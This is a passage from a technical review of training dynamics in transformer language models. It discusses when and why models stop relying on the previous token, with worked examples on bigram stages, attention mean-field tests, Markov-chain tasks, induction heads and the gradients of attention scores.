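A model that keeps improving on ordinary text has to stop relying on the previous token alone, so the sceptic is right that this departure is unsurprising. But the argument applies only once the loss is below $H_2$, and it doesn't establish how the model gets there. A model could use distant context from its first training step and never resemble a bigram table.

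A model's distance from the bigram probabilities can dip even if the model never goes through a bigram stage. Suppose B follows A half the time, D follows it the other half, and an earlier token determines which. A model with a vocabulary of four tokens starts by giving each a probability of 0.25. It then learns the full rule directly, and its probabilities move in a straight line from these starting values to the correct ones. The table below shows its distance from the bigram probabilities, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p)$, along the way.

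| Progress towards the full rule | Probability of the right token | Distance from the bigram table (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| one third | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| nine tenths | 0.925 | 1.19 |

The distance to the bigram table falls and then rises, although this model uses the earlier token from the start. It falls at first because the correct predictions, averaged over contexts, are the bigram table, so a model that moves towards them initially moves towards the table too. Similarly, overlap between unigram frequencies and the true distribution can by itself make a model approach those frequencies and later move away from them. This weakens Chang and Bergen's argument that the later departure shows the early approach was more than overlap.

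Their other evidence is stronger. A model that learned context directly would normally give "lollipop" more probability where it occurs, right from the start of training. The LSTM gave it less, as a model learning raw frequencies would. The distance of about 3.86 bits also fits models that had come close to the unigram distribution. For bigrams, the depth of the dip matters, and Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer transformer came within 0.3 nats of the bigram table.

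The order of the peaks is also hard to reconcile with direct learning. The direct learner ranks words by probability in the same order at every step after the first, so the n-gram model that best matches this ranking would also stay the same, rather than move from $n=1$ to $n=5$. The departure is therefore inevitable, but the stages that lead up to it result from how these models learn.

### Tokens that need longer context

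Tokens differ in how much context they need, and averages over a whole text hide these differences. "York" is easy to guess from the one token "New", while a character's name may depend on a sentence several pages back. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

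The loss on a single token tended to stay level, drop over a fairly short period and then level off again. Wang and colleagues fitted each curve with

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big]$$

where $t$ is the training step and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The loss on token $i$ falls by $\Delta_i$ to its final level $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$, and $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the fall is. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the step at which the loss is halfway down.

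A token's dependency length is the shortest context that recovers 90 percent of the predictive performance reached with the full context. If the previous token alone is enough, the dependency length is 1. Average learning time rose steadily with dependency length, up to the group of tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context.

We would expect this result if models gradually come to rely less on short contexts. It also suggests that the decline in previous-token dependence doesn't happen at a single point in training, since a model may already use long context for some tokens while it still predicts others from the last one or two. But Wang and colleagues found that models also learned rare tokens late, along with tokens in code and reasoning problems. They looked at these factors one at a time, so long-context tokens could be learned late partly because they are rarer or come from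 harder material.

Dependency length is also measured relative to what a model can do with the full text. A distant clue that the model never learns to use can't lengthen the measured dependency, even if a better model could use it.

### Replacing attention with its average

The studies discussed so far compare a model's predictions with statistics of text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) instead replaces what each attention head does in a particular text with what it does on average, and checks whether the model's predictions get worse.

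Their method distinguishes a token type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, from its occurrences in a text. "October" is one type, however many times it occurs. For a given checkpoint and head, the replacement works as follows.

1. Run the checkpoint on about 2 million tokens of web text. For each pair of types $s$ and $t$, record how much attention the head pays from an occurrence of $s$ to all earlier occurrences of $t$, and average this over the text.
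2. Divide the average by the expected number of occurrences of $t$ in the context. The result, $W_{st}$, is the head's typical attention from $s$ to a single occurrence of $t$.
3. Average the vectors that the head would move from occurrences of $t$. Call this average $\mu_t$.
4. Take a new context $X$ whose latest token has type $s$, and count how often each type occurs in it. If $n_t(X)$ is the count for $t$, the predicted attention to that type is

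$$\hat A_{st}(X)=\frac{n_t(X)\,W_{st}}{\sum_{t'}n_{t'}(X)\,W_{st'}}$$

5. Replace the head's output with $\sum_t \hat A_{st}(X)\,\mu_t$.

Adler and colleagues did this for every head in every layer and left the rest of the model, including the feed-forward layers, unchanged. They call the averages a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average effect. They measured the loss with the averages minus the model's ordinary loss, on 100,000 tokens not used to compute the averages.

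They tested 19 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M, 1.4B and 12B. Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat. At step 64, it lowered the loss by 0.001 nats in the 1.4B model and 0.006 in the 12B model. The models' own losses fell by more than three nats during this period, so what they had learned by then did not require attention to respond to the particular arrangement of a text.

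From around step 128 the two losses separated. By 100 billion training tokens, using the averages raised the loss by about 2.5 nats in the 1.4B model and 2.8 nats in the 12B model. The size of this late gap reflects both the useful information the averages leave out and damage to the model, so it is harder to interpret than the near absence of a gap early in training. In the 160M model, the loss with averages reached its lowest point at step 2,000 and then rose for a long time, probably because later parts of the model had come to rely on attention outputs that the averages could not supply.

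The gap opened at the same step in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. Adler and colleagues conclude that the amount of data, not model size, sets the timing. But every Pythia model trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the results from these three models don't show whether the timing depends on the amount of data or the number of updates.

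A fourth model, OLMo-2 7B, provides weak evidence that the gap's timing depends more on the number of training steps than on the number of tokens. OLMo trains on twice as many tokens per step as Pythia, and its earliest public checkpoint comes after 630 million tokens, or about 150 steps. Pythia's gap had already started to open by that many tokens, but OLMo's was still only 0.003 nats. However, OLMo also differs in design and training data, which could explain the later opening.

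### Is the early model literally a first-order Markov model?

The predicted attention depends not only on the latest token but also on which other token types occur in the context and how often, so the replacement does not show that the model's prediction depends on the latest token alone.

In the earlier example, A B C A, if a head whose latest token is A typically gives twice as much attention to an A as to a B or a C, the two As together get four sixths of the attention, and B and C get one sixth each. The text B A C A contains the same tokens and has the same last token, so the replaced model must make the same prediction for it. An induction head would instead raise the probability of B in the first text, where B followed the earlier A, and of C in the second, where C did.

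The text E B C A also ends in A, but the replaced model can make a different prediction for it because the counts have changed. The experiment therefore shows that early Pythia models don't need the order of the tokens before the last one. A first-order Markov model would also have to ignore which tokens those were.

Adler and colleagues could test this with an average they already use to predict how the average representation of a type changes from layer to layer. If they averaged each head's attention and values over all contexts with the same latest token, without adjusting them to the tokens present, the replaced output would depend only on the latest token. They describe early models as indistinguishable from this coarser average, but their loss experiment used the version that depends on counts.

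The early models may well come close to passing the stricter test, because their attention is nearly even, as the next part describes. With even attention over 500 tokens, each token supplies only 0.2 percent of a head's output, so changing one distant token makes almost no difference. The overall mix of tokens could still matter, for example by distinguishing a page of code from a page of fiction.

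The replacement also tracks only the 1,000 most common types in that mix and groups the rest under a single average vector. This removes the replaced heads' information about which rare words a text contains, and those words carry much of its topic. Removing this information did not raise the early models' loss.

The restriction to common types is also the main limitation. Adler and colleagues replaced attention only where the latest token was one of the 1,000 tracked types, which is about 65 percent of positions, and kept the model's own attention elsewhere. They repeated the test on Pythia 160M with 2,000 and 4,000 types, which cover 72 and 80 percent of positions, and the loss gaps up to step 64 were within 0.001 nats of one another. How the early models use context after rarer tokens remains untested.

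Individual predictions could also change in ways that cancel out, leaving the average loss unchanged. But at the same checkpoints, the outputs of individual heads were close in direction to their averages, which makes large changes of this kind less likely.

Trained models use much more than the previous token. Adler and colleagues took 60 passages of ordinary text, kept the final token in place and shuffled everything before it. This raised the average loss by 2.5 nats in GPT-2 small and 2.7 nats in Gemma-2 2B. It would not change the loss of a first-order Markov model, which predicts the next token from the final token alone.

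### When attention starts to distinguish between tokens

Adler and colleagues also used the averages to track how attention changes. They compared $W$, a head's typical attention from one type to another, between neighbouring checkpoints using linear CKA, which equals 1 when the pattern has not changed. They report that the averaged attention barely changes up to step 128, while the loss falls steeply, and that learning in this period happens in the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the values that heads move. In their detailed figures, however, the averaged attention starts to change earlier, especially in the largest model.

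| Checkpoints compared | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| steps 32 and 64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| steps 64 and 128 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| steps 128 and 256 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| steps 256 and 512 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The description "barely moves up to step 128" fits only the 1.4B model. In the 12B model, attention had already changed substantially between steps 64 and 128, before the loss gap opened. Attention can change before the gap opens because Adler and colleagues recalculated the averages at every checkpoint, so a head can start to favour some types over others without making the replacement less accurate. The gap opens only when the model benefits from something that the averages for each type don't capture, such as the order of the tokens.

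Selectivity is how unevenly a head divides its attention among token types, after correcting for how often each type occurs. For each type of latest token, it is measured as the standard deviation of $\log W_{st}$ over the other types. At the start of training this was about 0.4, a factor of $e^{0.4}\approx1.5$, which is about as much variation as random weights produce. A common token received more attention in total, but only because there were more copies of it.

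Adler and colleagues report that by the end of training, attention varied by a factor of more than 20. That factor can't be typical of all heads throughout training, because they also report an average of about 4 for the 12B model at its mid-training peak. Heads differed greatly, and the attention of some stayed almost as even as at the start. It is therefore safer to apply the factor of 20 to strongly selective heads than to the model as a whole. Heads began to diverge at around step 128, close to when averages alone stopped being enough for the models.

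The measure detects only preferences for types of token, so it misses other kinds of selectivity. A head that always attends one position back has no such preference of its own, and its averages reflect which tokens tend to be neighbours. When Adler and colleagues average the behaviour of heads in trained GPT-2 small over many texts, several previous-token heads are among the least unusual, although the averages predict these heads' attention badly in any single text.

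### Recall from earlier in the text

A test borrowed from research on human memory also provides evidence that the order of earlier tokens comes to matter. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on Wikipedia articles, and GPT-2 small on two larger samples of web text. At several points in training, they gave the models a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by a token repeated from the middle of the list. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each token in the list as the next token.

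They plotted these probabilities by lag, which is the distance from the earlier copy of the repeated token, not from the end of the text. If the list is G R D B T H M and the final token is B, then T has a lag of +1 and D a lag of −1. A high value at +1 means that the model repeats what followed B last time, perhaps 250 tokens ago. It does not measure attention to the previous position.

A bigram model would not produce such a peak. It would give T the same probability after B wherever T stood in the list, and because the order is random, the average probability would be the same at every lag. In the trained models, the probability at lag +1 rose about tenfold after roughly 1,000 training iterations. The peak disappeared when Mistry and colleagues switched off the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5 percent of the total. Switching off the same number of other heads in the same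 layers had a much smaller effect.

The test measures only one use of context, on random lists that are unlike ordinary text. A model could learn to use topic or phrasing, and so depend much less on the previous token, without showing any peak at +1. So the peak indicates that the dependence has weakened, but not when it began to weaken.

Mistry and colleagues applied the same analysis to attention, using a list of 500 tokens followed by an exact repeat. In heads whose attention peaked just after the earlier copy of the current token, they measured how strongly attention was also weighted towards the more recent part of the list. In GPT-2 small trained on Wikipedia, this weighting was close to zero at iteration 500. It was 15 times as strong by iteration 1,000 and about 30 times as strong by iteration 3,000. It grew during the same period in which the model learned to repeat what had followed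 a token hundreds of positions earlier.

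## Does the dependence always fall, or does it follow the training data?

The dependence follows the training data. Language models come to depend less on the previous token because longer context helps predict text, but the same architecture trained on other data can come to depend on it more. The clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial sequences, for which researchers can work out the best possible predictor and compare the model with it throughout training.

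### A new Markov chain for every sequence

In Edelman and colleagues' task, the model must estimate a new first-order transition table from each sequence. The main experiments used 100-token sequences with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Two simple predictors serve as references. The in-context unigram predictor gives each token a probability proportional to its frequency in the sequence so far. The in-context bigram predictor counts only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the latest token, and is close to the best possible predictor.

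A two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers began by giving every token the same probability. Its loss dropped quickly until its predictions resembled those of the unigram predictor, then barely improved for a long time. The loss then dropped rapidly again as the predictions shifted from the unigram predictor towards the bigram predictor. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though not at exactly the same steps.

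The latest token therefore matters more at the end of training than on the plateau. Changing that token hardly affects a unigram prediction, because it is one count among many, but can completely change a bigram prediction.

The earlier tokens also come to matter more. The table gives values in nats for two possible tokens and sequences long enough for the counts to be accurate.

| Predictor | Loss | Information from the latest token, given the chain | Information from earlier tokens, given the latest |
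|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| In-context unigram | 0.56 | 0 | 0.10 |
| In-context bigram | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The last column is the conditional mutual information defined earlier, which also rises in language models. Both columns can rise together because the model needs the earlier tokens to estimate the table and the latest token to choose a row. Previous-token dependence increases here in the sense that the latest token makes more difference within a given sequence, but it never determines the prediction by itself.

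The models also skip the early stage in which language models learn a fixed bigram table. Averaged over all chains, the best such table predicts that the latest token will repeat with probability 0.59. This improves on uniform guessing by only 0.02 nats, while counting tokens in the sequence improves on it by 0.13 nats. In ordinary text, a fixed bigram table improves prediction far more, which probably explains why language models learn one so early.

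Edelman and colleagues also trained models on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two. With three heads in each layer, the model went from uniform to unigram, bigram and finally trigram prediction. So within a single training run, a model can first learn to predict from the latest token alone and later learn to use the one before it as well. Models with one head per layer did no better than bigram prediction.

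### Does the unigram stage help or delay learning?

To test whether the unigram predictor helps or hinders learning the bigram predictor, Edelman and colleagues varied the mix of two-token chains used in training. At one extreme, the two rows of each transition table were nearly equal, so token frequencies were almost all there was to learn. At the other, the rows were near mirror images. For example, if A followed A with probability 0.8, then B followed B with a probability close to 0.8. Both tokens are then about equally common in the long run, so their frequencies are almost no help in predicting the next token.

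Models trained on the mirrored chains learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original mix. Edelman and colleagues take this as evidence that the unigram solution delays the better one.

But mirroring the rows also increases how much the model can reduce its loss by learning bigrams. In the original mix, the bigram predictor's loss is about 0.08 nats below the unigram predictor's. With exactly mirrored rows, the difference is about 0.19 nats. Some of the speed-up may come from this larger difference, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the unigram signal.

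A calculation on a simplified model gives the delay explanation more support. The model has one set of weights for how far back the first layer attends and another for which tokens the second layer treats as matching. The weights within each set start out equal, and training then proceeds as follows.

1. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching each token with itself, which is correct. It pushes the first layer mostly towards the current position, which is wrong.
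2. If the second layer has not changed much by then, the combination is exactly the unigram predictor.
3. Once the second layer has begun to match identical tokens, the next step favours looking one position back.

So the first layer gets a useful signal only after the second has begun to learn. With mirrored chains, the strong initial push towards the current position disappears. In practice, however, the simplified model spends little or no time at the unigram solution, so Edelman and colleagues can only suggest that a similar mechanism delays learning in the full transformer.

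One-layer models never got past the unigram predictor, even when trained eight times longer. Adding feed-forward layers or changing the type of position embedding made no difference. The most likely reason, as with induction heads, is that the keys in a single layer carry no information about which token came before. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough in principle for Markov chains of any order.

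### A trap for single-layer models

A model can also get stuck at unigram prediction even when it could do better. Makkuva and colleagues' one-layer transformer got stuck there on one of their fixed first-order chains of 0s and 1s. Let $p$ be the probability that a 0 is followed by a 1, and $q$ the probability that a 1 is followed by a 0. They proved that when $p+q>1$ and the embedding and output layers share weights, the loss has a local minimum at which the model ignores its input and always predicts the long-run frequencies.

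The direct path through the residual stream gives a rough idea of why. Let $e$ be the difference between the embeddings of 1 and 0. With shared weights, the same vector scores the next symbol, so a latest symbol of 1 adds $\|e\|^2$ to the logit of 1. This term can only make repeats more likely. When $p+q>1$, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, so letting $e$ grow from zero moves the predictions in the wrong direction. The other parts of the layer could reverse the effect, but a small change to them isn't enough.

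If the output layer has its own weights, they can point in the opposite direction to the embedding weights. The local minimum then becomes a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions still lowers the loss, and in the experiments the model reached the best solution. Makkuva and colleagues observed that models with two or more layers also reached it with shared weights, after a plateau at the unigram loss, but they did not prove this.

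A model caught in the trap can have a loss close to the minimum and still be entirely wrong about how the next symbol depends on the latest one. Its excess loss equals the mutual information between neighbouring symbols, which is about 0.05 nats for the earlier example of $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$.

Makkuva and colleagues found a more persistent failure when they interleaved two independent chains, so that each symbol depends on the one two positions back, not the one immediately before it. Models of every depth they tried predicted only the long-run frequencies of the symbols. A one-layer model learned the correct rule when its attention was limited to no more than about the last 50 symbols, but failed when the limit was 100. Deeper models needed even shorter limits. Ordinary training may therefore miss a simple dependence in the data.

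### Why predictors with too short a history hold up training

Plateaus also occur at higher orders, where single-layer traps can't explain them. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* shows that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, a predictor that uses too short a history sits at a point where the gradient almost vanishes. The argument starts from the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla L=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_s\big(p(s\mid c)-P(s\mid c)\big)\,\nabla\log p(s\mid c)\Big]$$

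Here $p(s\mid c)$ is the model's probability for token $s$ after context $c$, and $P(s\mid c)$ is the true probability. Each term multiplies the model's error by how much a small change in the weights would change the prediction. Errors can be large in individual contexts and still cancel in the average.

In a trigram task, the next token depends on the last two. Suppose that in one sequence A comes before half of the Bs and D before the other half, and that C follows "A B" with probability 0.9 and "D B" with probability 0.1. A model that has learned only bigrams gives C a probability of 0.5 after every B, so it underestimates C by 0.4 after "A B" and overestimates it by 0.4 after "D B". If a small change in a weight affects the prediction equally in both cases, the two errors cancel and the gradient for that weight is zero.

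To reduce the loss, the model must treat the two cases differently. Near the bigram solution, small changes to individual weights don't let it do so:

1. One first-layer head copies the token one position back, and the second layer uses this copy to find earlier places where the latest token occurred.
2. A second head could copy the token two positions back, but at the bigram solution constructed in the paper its output is zero. The second layer also gives no weight to the place where that output would go.
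3. Changing the head's output alone has no effect, because the second layer doesn't use it. Changing only the second layer has no effect either, because there is nothing there to use.
4. The two changes help only in combination, and the gradient measures the effect of each weight on its own.

Positions that do not match the latest token contribute little gradient, because they receive almost no attention at this solution and softmax makes the gradient through a position shrink along with its attention weight. The same reasoning applies to a unigram predictor in a bigram task, and to any shorter history in a longer n-gram task.

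The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights, so the paper calls these solutions near-stationary. In its experiment, with five possible tokens and sequences of 32 tokens, the loss flattened where the theory predicts, including at the plateau described earlier, where both heads attend to the previous token. The theory doesn't predict how long a plateau lasts or how it ends.

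It also doesn't explain why the model should learn about the latest token first. When all transition tables of this type are equally likely, the token two positions back is on average as informative as the latest one. The paper finds that, under some further assumptions, a predictor that matches only that earlier token is also near-stationary. Something else, perhaps how training starts, must therefore explain why both heads in the experiment settled on the previous token.

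### Blends of unigram and bigram prediction

The predictors so far have had whole-number orders, but a trained model can fall between two orders. The theoretical arguments assume that an induction head attends only to exact matches. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when attention is less sharp.

In the simplest case, an induction head gives every earlier position a score of $\beta$ if the token before it matches the latest token, and 0 otherwise. After softmax, a matching position has $e^\beta$ times the weight of any other. If $n$ is the number of positions considered and $K$ the number of matches, the resulting prediction is

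$$p=\lambda\,p_{\text{bigram}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{unigram}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{(e^\beta-1)K}{n+(e^\beta-1)K}$$

where both component predictions come from counts in the sequence. At $\beta=0$ the model is a pure unigram predictor, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes a pure bigram predictor.

In the earlier sequence 1 2 1 1 2 1, five tokens have a token before them. Three of those five follow a 1, and two of those three are 2s. The probability that the next token is a 2 changes with $\beta$ as follows.

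| $\beta$ | Share of the bigram prediction, $\lambda$ | Probability of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.67 |

At $\beta=1$, the model is about half unigram and half bigram, so the latest token could in principle gain influence gradually as attention sharpens. D'Angelo and colleagues compared models only at the end of training, so their results don't show whether $\beta$ rises smoothly or jumps during training.

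The mixture also depends on the sequence. With $\beta=3$ and 100 earlier positions, the bigram share is about 0.90 if 50 of them match and 0.16 if one does. The same weights can therefore give predictions that depend heavily on the latest token when the sequence provides good evidence about what follows it, and mostly on overall frequencies when it doesn't. Using overall frequencies is sensible when data are scarce, because a table row estimated from one example is unreliable.

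The head can also handle sparse data by giving a fixed amount of attention to a marker at the start of every sequence, which lets it add the same small count to every possible token. In the example above, adding one to each count changes the bigram estimate from 2/3 to the 3/5 calculated earlier.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained both a simplified and a standard two-layer transformer on second-order chains with five possible tokens. The models used whichever mechanism suited the data. When the rows of the transition table were independent, models with the marker relied on added counts, while models without it blended orders. When contexts with the same latest token tended to have similar successors, the models blended orders even with the marker available. In the simplified models, attention then favoured earlier contexts that matched on the latest token over those that matched only on the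 token before it. This ordering follows the structure of the data, although D'Angelo and colleagues did not prove it optimal.

### When the context determines which token matters

In the examples so far, the next token always depends on the same earlier positions. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) varies the position from one sequence to the next. All sequences share one transition table, which the model can store in its weights, but the model has to infer each sequence's lag, the number of steps from the next token back to the token that determines it. With a lag of 1, the next token depends on the latest token, and with a lag of 3, it depends on the token two positions before the latest one.

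Suppose the table makes B follow A, C follow B, and A follow C, each with probability 0.9, and the possible lags are 1 and 2. These two sequences end in the same two tokens:

- A B C A B C A fits a lag of 1, since each token is the usual successor of the one before it. The final A makes B the most likely next token.
- A A B B C C A fits a lag of 2, since each token from the third onwards is the usual successor of the one two steps earlier. The next token then depends on the final C, so A is the most likely.

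Changing the latest token would completely change the prediction in the first sequence, but would have no effect in the second once the lag was clear. Averaging over both types of sequence would give a moderate dependence that doesn't describe either type.

D'Angelo and colleagues call the circuit that solves this task a selective induction head. It needs three layers.

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the tokens at the possible lags, in proportion to how likely each is to lead to the current token. In A A B B C C A, the second B gives a weight of about 0.95 to the A two steps back and 0.05 to the B just before it.
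2. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence, separately for each lag. The averages in this example are 0.68 for a lag of 2 and 0.32 for a lag of 1.
3. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the highest average and copies it. The output layer then looks up its likely successors in the stored table.

Standard three-layer transformers trained on the task developed similar attention patterns and predicted about as well as a method that picks the most likely lag. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tested, and adding layers beyond three did not improve performance. The construction relies on the correct lag having the highest average in the long run. D'Angelo and colleagues proved this only for special cases and otherwise checked it numerically.

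Attention in the third layer can therefore be just as selective whether it focuses on the latest token or on earlier ones. Where it focuses depends on the sequence, so sharper attention does not by itself mean less dependence on the latest token.

### How the training data set the direction

The training loss explains these cases. Let $B$ be the predictor that is given the process that generates the training sequences, but not the settings used for the current sequence, and that updates its probabilities for those settings as it reads. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) shows that the expected loss of any other predictor exceeds that of $B$ by exactly that predictor's average divergence from $B$. The predictions of $B$ are therefore the only ones that minimize the expected training loss, and the training data determine how much they depend on the latest token.

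A trained network may not reach this optimum, so Feder and Urbanke compared transformers with $B$ on Markov chains with up to 64 possible tokens. In one test, the latest token appeared for the first time, so the sequence had not yet shown what follows it. In one family of chains, the next-token probabilities are partly shared across all current tokens, so transitions from other tokens are informative. After 64 tokens, a model trained on this family saved 0.79 bits compared with uniform guessing. In a second family, the probabilities after one token are unrelated to those after another, and a model trained on it saved less than 0.0005 bits because it correctly made almost no use of the other transitions.

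To test the effect of token order, Feder and Urbanke also trained one model on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn token frequencies but not which tokens tend to follow which. The training data included chains in which the latest token was irrelevant and chains in which it mattered a lot. On unshuffled sequences where the latest token was irrelevant, the model trained on ordinary sequences did slightly worse than the other, as expected, because looking for a pattern that isn't there makes predictions worse. On one of the more strongly ordered types, it did better by 0.263 bits after 64 tokens, close to the 0.262 bits calculated for ideal predictors. The same model, with its weights unchanged, thus relied more or less on the latest token depending on the evidence in the sequence.

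The model adapts only within the range of its training data, so the dependence follows that data even when the text in front of the model has a different structure. In another experiment, each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently, and the models learned to use this independence. Feder and Urbanke then relabelled the tokens in the test sequences so that the symbols no longer changed independently. After 1,024 tokens, the model's loss was still 2.31 bits above that of a predictor that knew the true chain, close to the 2.24 bits expected from a predictor that continues to assume independence.

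Small models can also fail to learn the dependence present in their data. When the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer models did slightly worse than a method that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the ideal predictor. Together with the one-layer traps and the interleaved chains of Makkuva and colleagues, these results show that training tends to move a model towards the dependence in its data, but how close it gets varies with the architecture and the amount of training. The model often passes through simpler predictors on the way and may stop at one of them.

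For text, this tendency produces the decline described in the previous section, but attention itself does not require the decline. If the corpus came from a single first-order Markov chain, the bigram table would give the best possible predictions, and earlier tokens would not improve the predictions of a model that had learned it.

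## Why does attention start broad and then concentrate?

A new attention head spreads its attention almost evenly, because its random parameters give all positions similar scores and softmax turns similar scores into similar attention weights. To concentrate attention, training must make some scores much larger than others. This happens slowly at first, because no single score has much effect on the loss until other parts of the network can use what the head selects.

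In at least one language model, attention concentrates mostly early in training. *$S^3$* (2026) measured attention entropy at public checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, using the same ten passages of 1,024 tokens. The entire fall in entropy occurred within about the first 2 percent of training, or roughly 3,000 steps. Another language model wrote the passages as solutions to competition mathematics problems, so the timing may differ on ordinary text.

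### The gradient of an attention score

Suppose one position attends to $T$ positions with scores $s_j$, weights $\alpha_j$ and values $v_j$, and the head outputs the weighted average $o=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$. Let $u=\partial L/\partial o$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$, so moving $o$ against $u$ lowers the loss. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the effect of a single score $s_k$ as follows.

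1. The output is linear in the weights, so $\partial L/\partial\alpha_j=u\cdot v_j$.
2. The weights sum to one, so raising $s_k$ raises $\alpha_k$ and lowers all the others. Softmax gives $\partial\alpha_j/\partial s_k=\alpha_j(\delta_{jk}-\alpha_k)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiplying these and summing over $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=\alpha_k\,u\cdot(v_k-o)$$

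The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention score is the attention weight times the dot product of two vectors: the output gradient, and the difference between that position's value and the attention-weighted average value. Gradient descent therefore raises a score if its value would reduce the loss more than the current average does. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same rule and points out that it has the form of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when its reward is above average.

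The formula also shows why attention tends to move towards tokens that improve on bigram prediction. Suppose that after the text A B C A, the bigram pathway gives B a probability of 0.2, and that the value at B's position raises the logit of B by one unit while the other values do nothing. Then $u\cdot v_B$ is $0.2-1$ when B comes next and $0.2$ when it doesn't. If B comes next in a fraction $q$ of such texts, the average is $0.2-q$, so the score of B's position rises only if B comes next more often than the bigram pathway predicts.

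At the same time, each value moves in the direction that lowers the loss for the positions attending to it, in proportion to their attention. A helpful value receives more attention, which makes its updates larger. Agarwal and colleagues found this feedback loop in simulations on artificial data, where attention often settled early while the values continued to improve. In a transformer, one matrix produces the values for all tokens, so changing the value of one token can also change the others.

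### Small weights give small gradients

With even attention over $T$ positions, each weight is $1/T$, so the gradient for each score is also of order $1/T$. Suppose $T=100$, one position is relevant, and the other 99 share a value $v_0$. If the relevant position's score is $\Delta$ higher than the others, its weight is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+99e^{-\Delta}}$$

and the gradient for its score is $\alpha(1-\alpha)\,u\cdot(v_k-v_0)$. The table shows how attention would concentrate if gradient descent acted directly on the scores and $u\cdot(v_k-v_0)$ stayed constant. One unit of time is how long the score would take to rise by 1 without the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$.

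| Score advantage $\Delta$ | Weight $\alpha$ | Factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |
| 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 93 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 14 |
| 6.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 14 |

Each row adds the same amount to the score, but the first takes more than six times as long as either of the others. A researcher watching the attention map would see little change for a long time and then see attention concentrate rapidly, even though the benefit of attending to the relevant position never changed.

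In a real network the start is even slower, because $u\cdot(v_k-v_0)$ is not constant. With random initial weights, the value of a relevant token is as likely to push the prediction the wrong way as the right way, so the gradients largely cancel across examples. If all the values are equal, the gradient is exactly zero. The network first has to learn values and output weights that make the relevant token useful.

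*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) finds that if attention starts out even, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish as the text gets longer. The embeddings still receive a gradient through the residual connections, which bypass attention, so other parts of the network can learn in the meantime. Starting with uneven attention avoids the vanishing gradients, but attention then gets stuck on a few tokens.

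### Output weights before attention

Bietti and colleagues tested the order of learning by freezing parts of a simplified two-layer model for the first 300 iterations. They trained it only to predict characters that the context determines, namely those that follow repeated triggers. Training the matrices that control attention achieved nothing until the second layer's output matrix had learned which attended character should raise which prediction. The output matrix could learn this by itself while attention was still spread almost evenly, but the model's accuracy remained poor.

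The output matrix can learn while attention is still spread evenly because the correct character always appears somewhere in the context, following an earlier occurrence of the same trigger, while other characters are no more common than usual. The correct character makes up only a small part of the average that the head produces, but it is present in every example, so its effect accumulates. Once the output matrix has learned to use it, positions that contain it have better-than-average values, and training then favors shifting attention towards them.

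The second layer's attention was also easier to learn before the first layer's attention than after it. Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps can build an induction head, updating first the output matrix, then the second layer's attention, and then the first layer's. The proof assumes unlimited data and fixed random embeddings with very many dimensions. Their experiments used artificial sequences, not ordinary text.

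The data affected which part of the model learned slowly. Learning took longer when there were few triggers or only rare ones, probably because the output matrix had fewer useful examples. It also took longer when the triggers changed from one sequence to the next, and in that case the attention matrices seemed to be the bottleneck. The previous-token head learned its pattern much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones. It usually needs to mark only the first appearance of a trigger, which tends to come early in the sequence.

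This theorem shows that learning the output weights first can work, but not that the opposite order fails. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove that the opposite order fails on a simple task. A model with one attention head has to learn to detect whether a word contains a particular letter, without being told which letter matters. The model has one attention score and one output weight for each letter of the alphabet.

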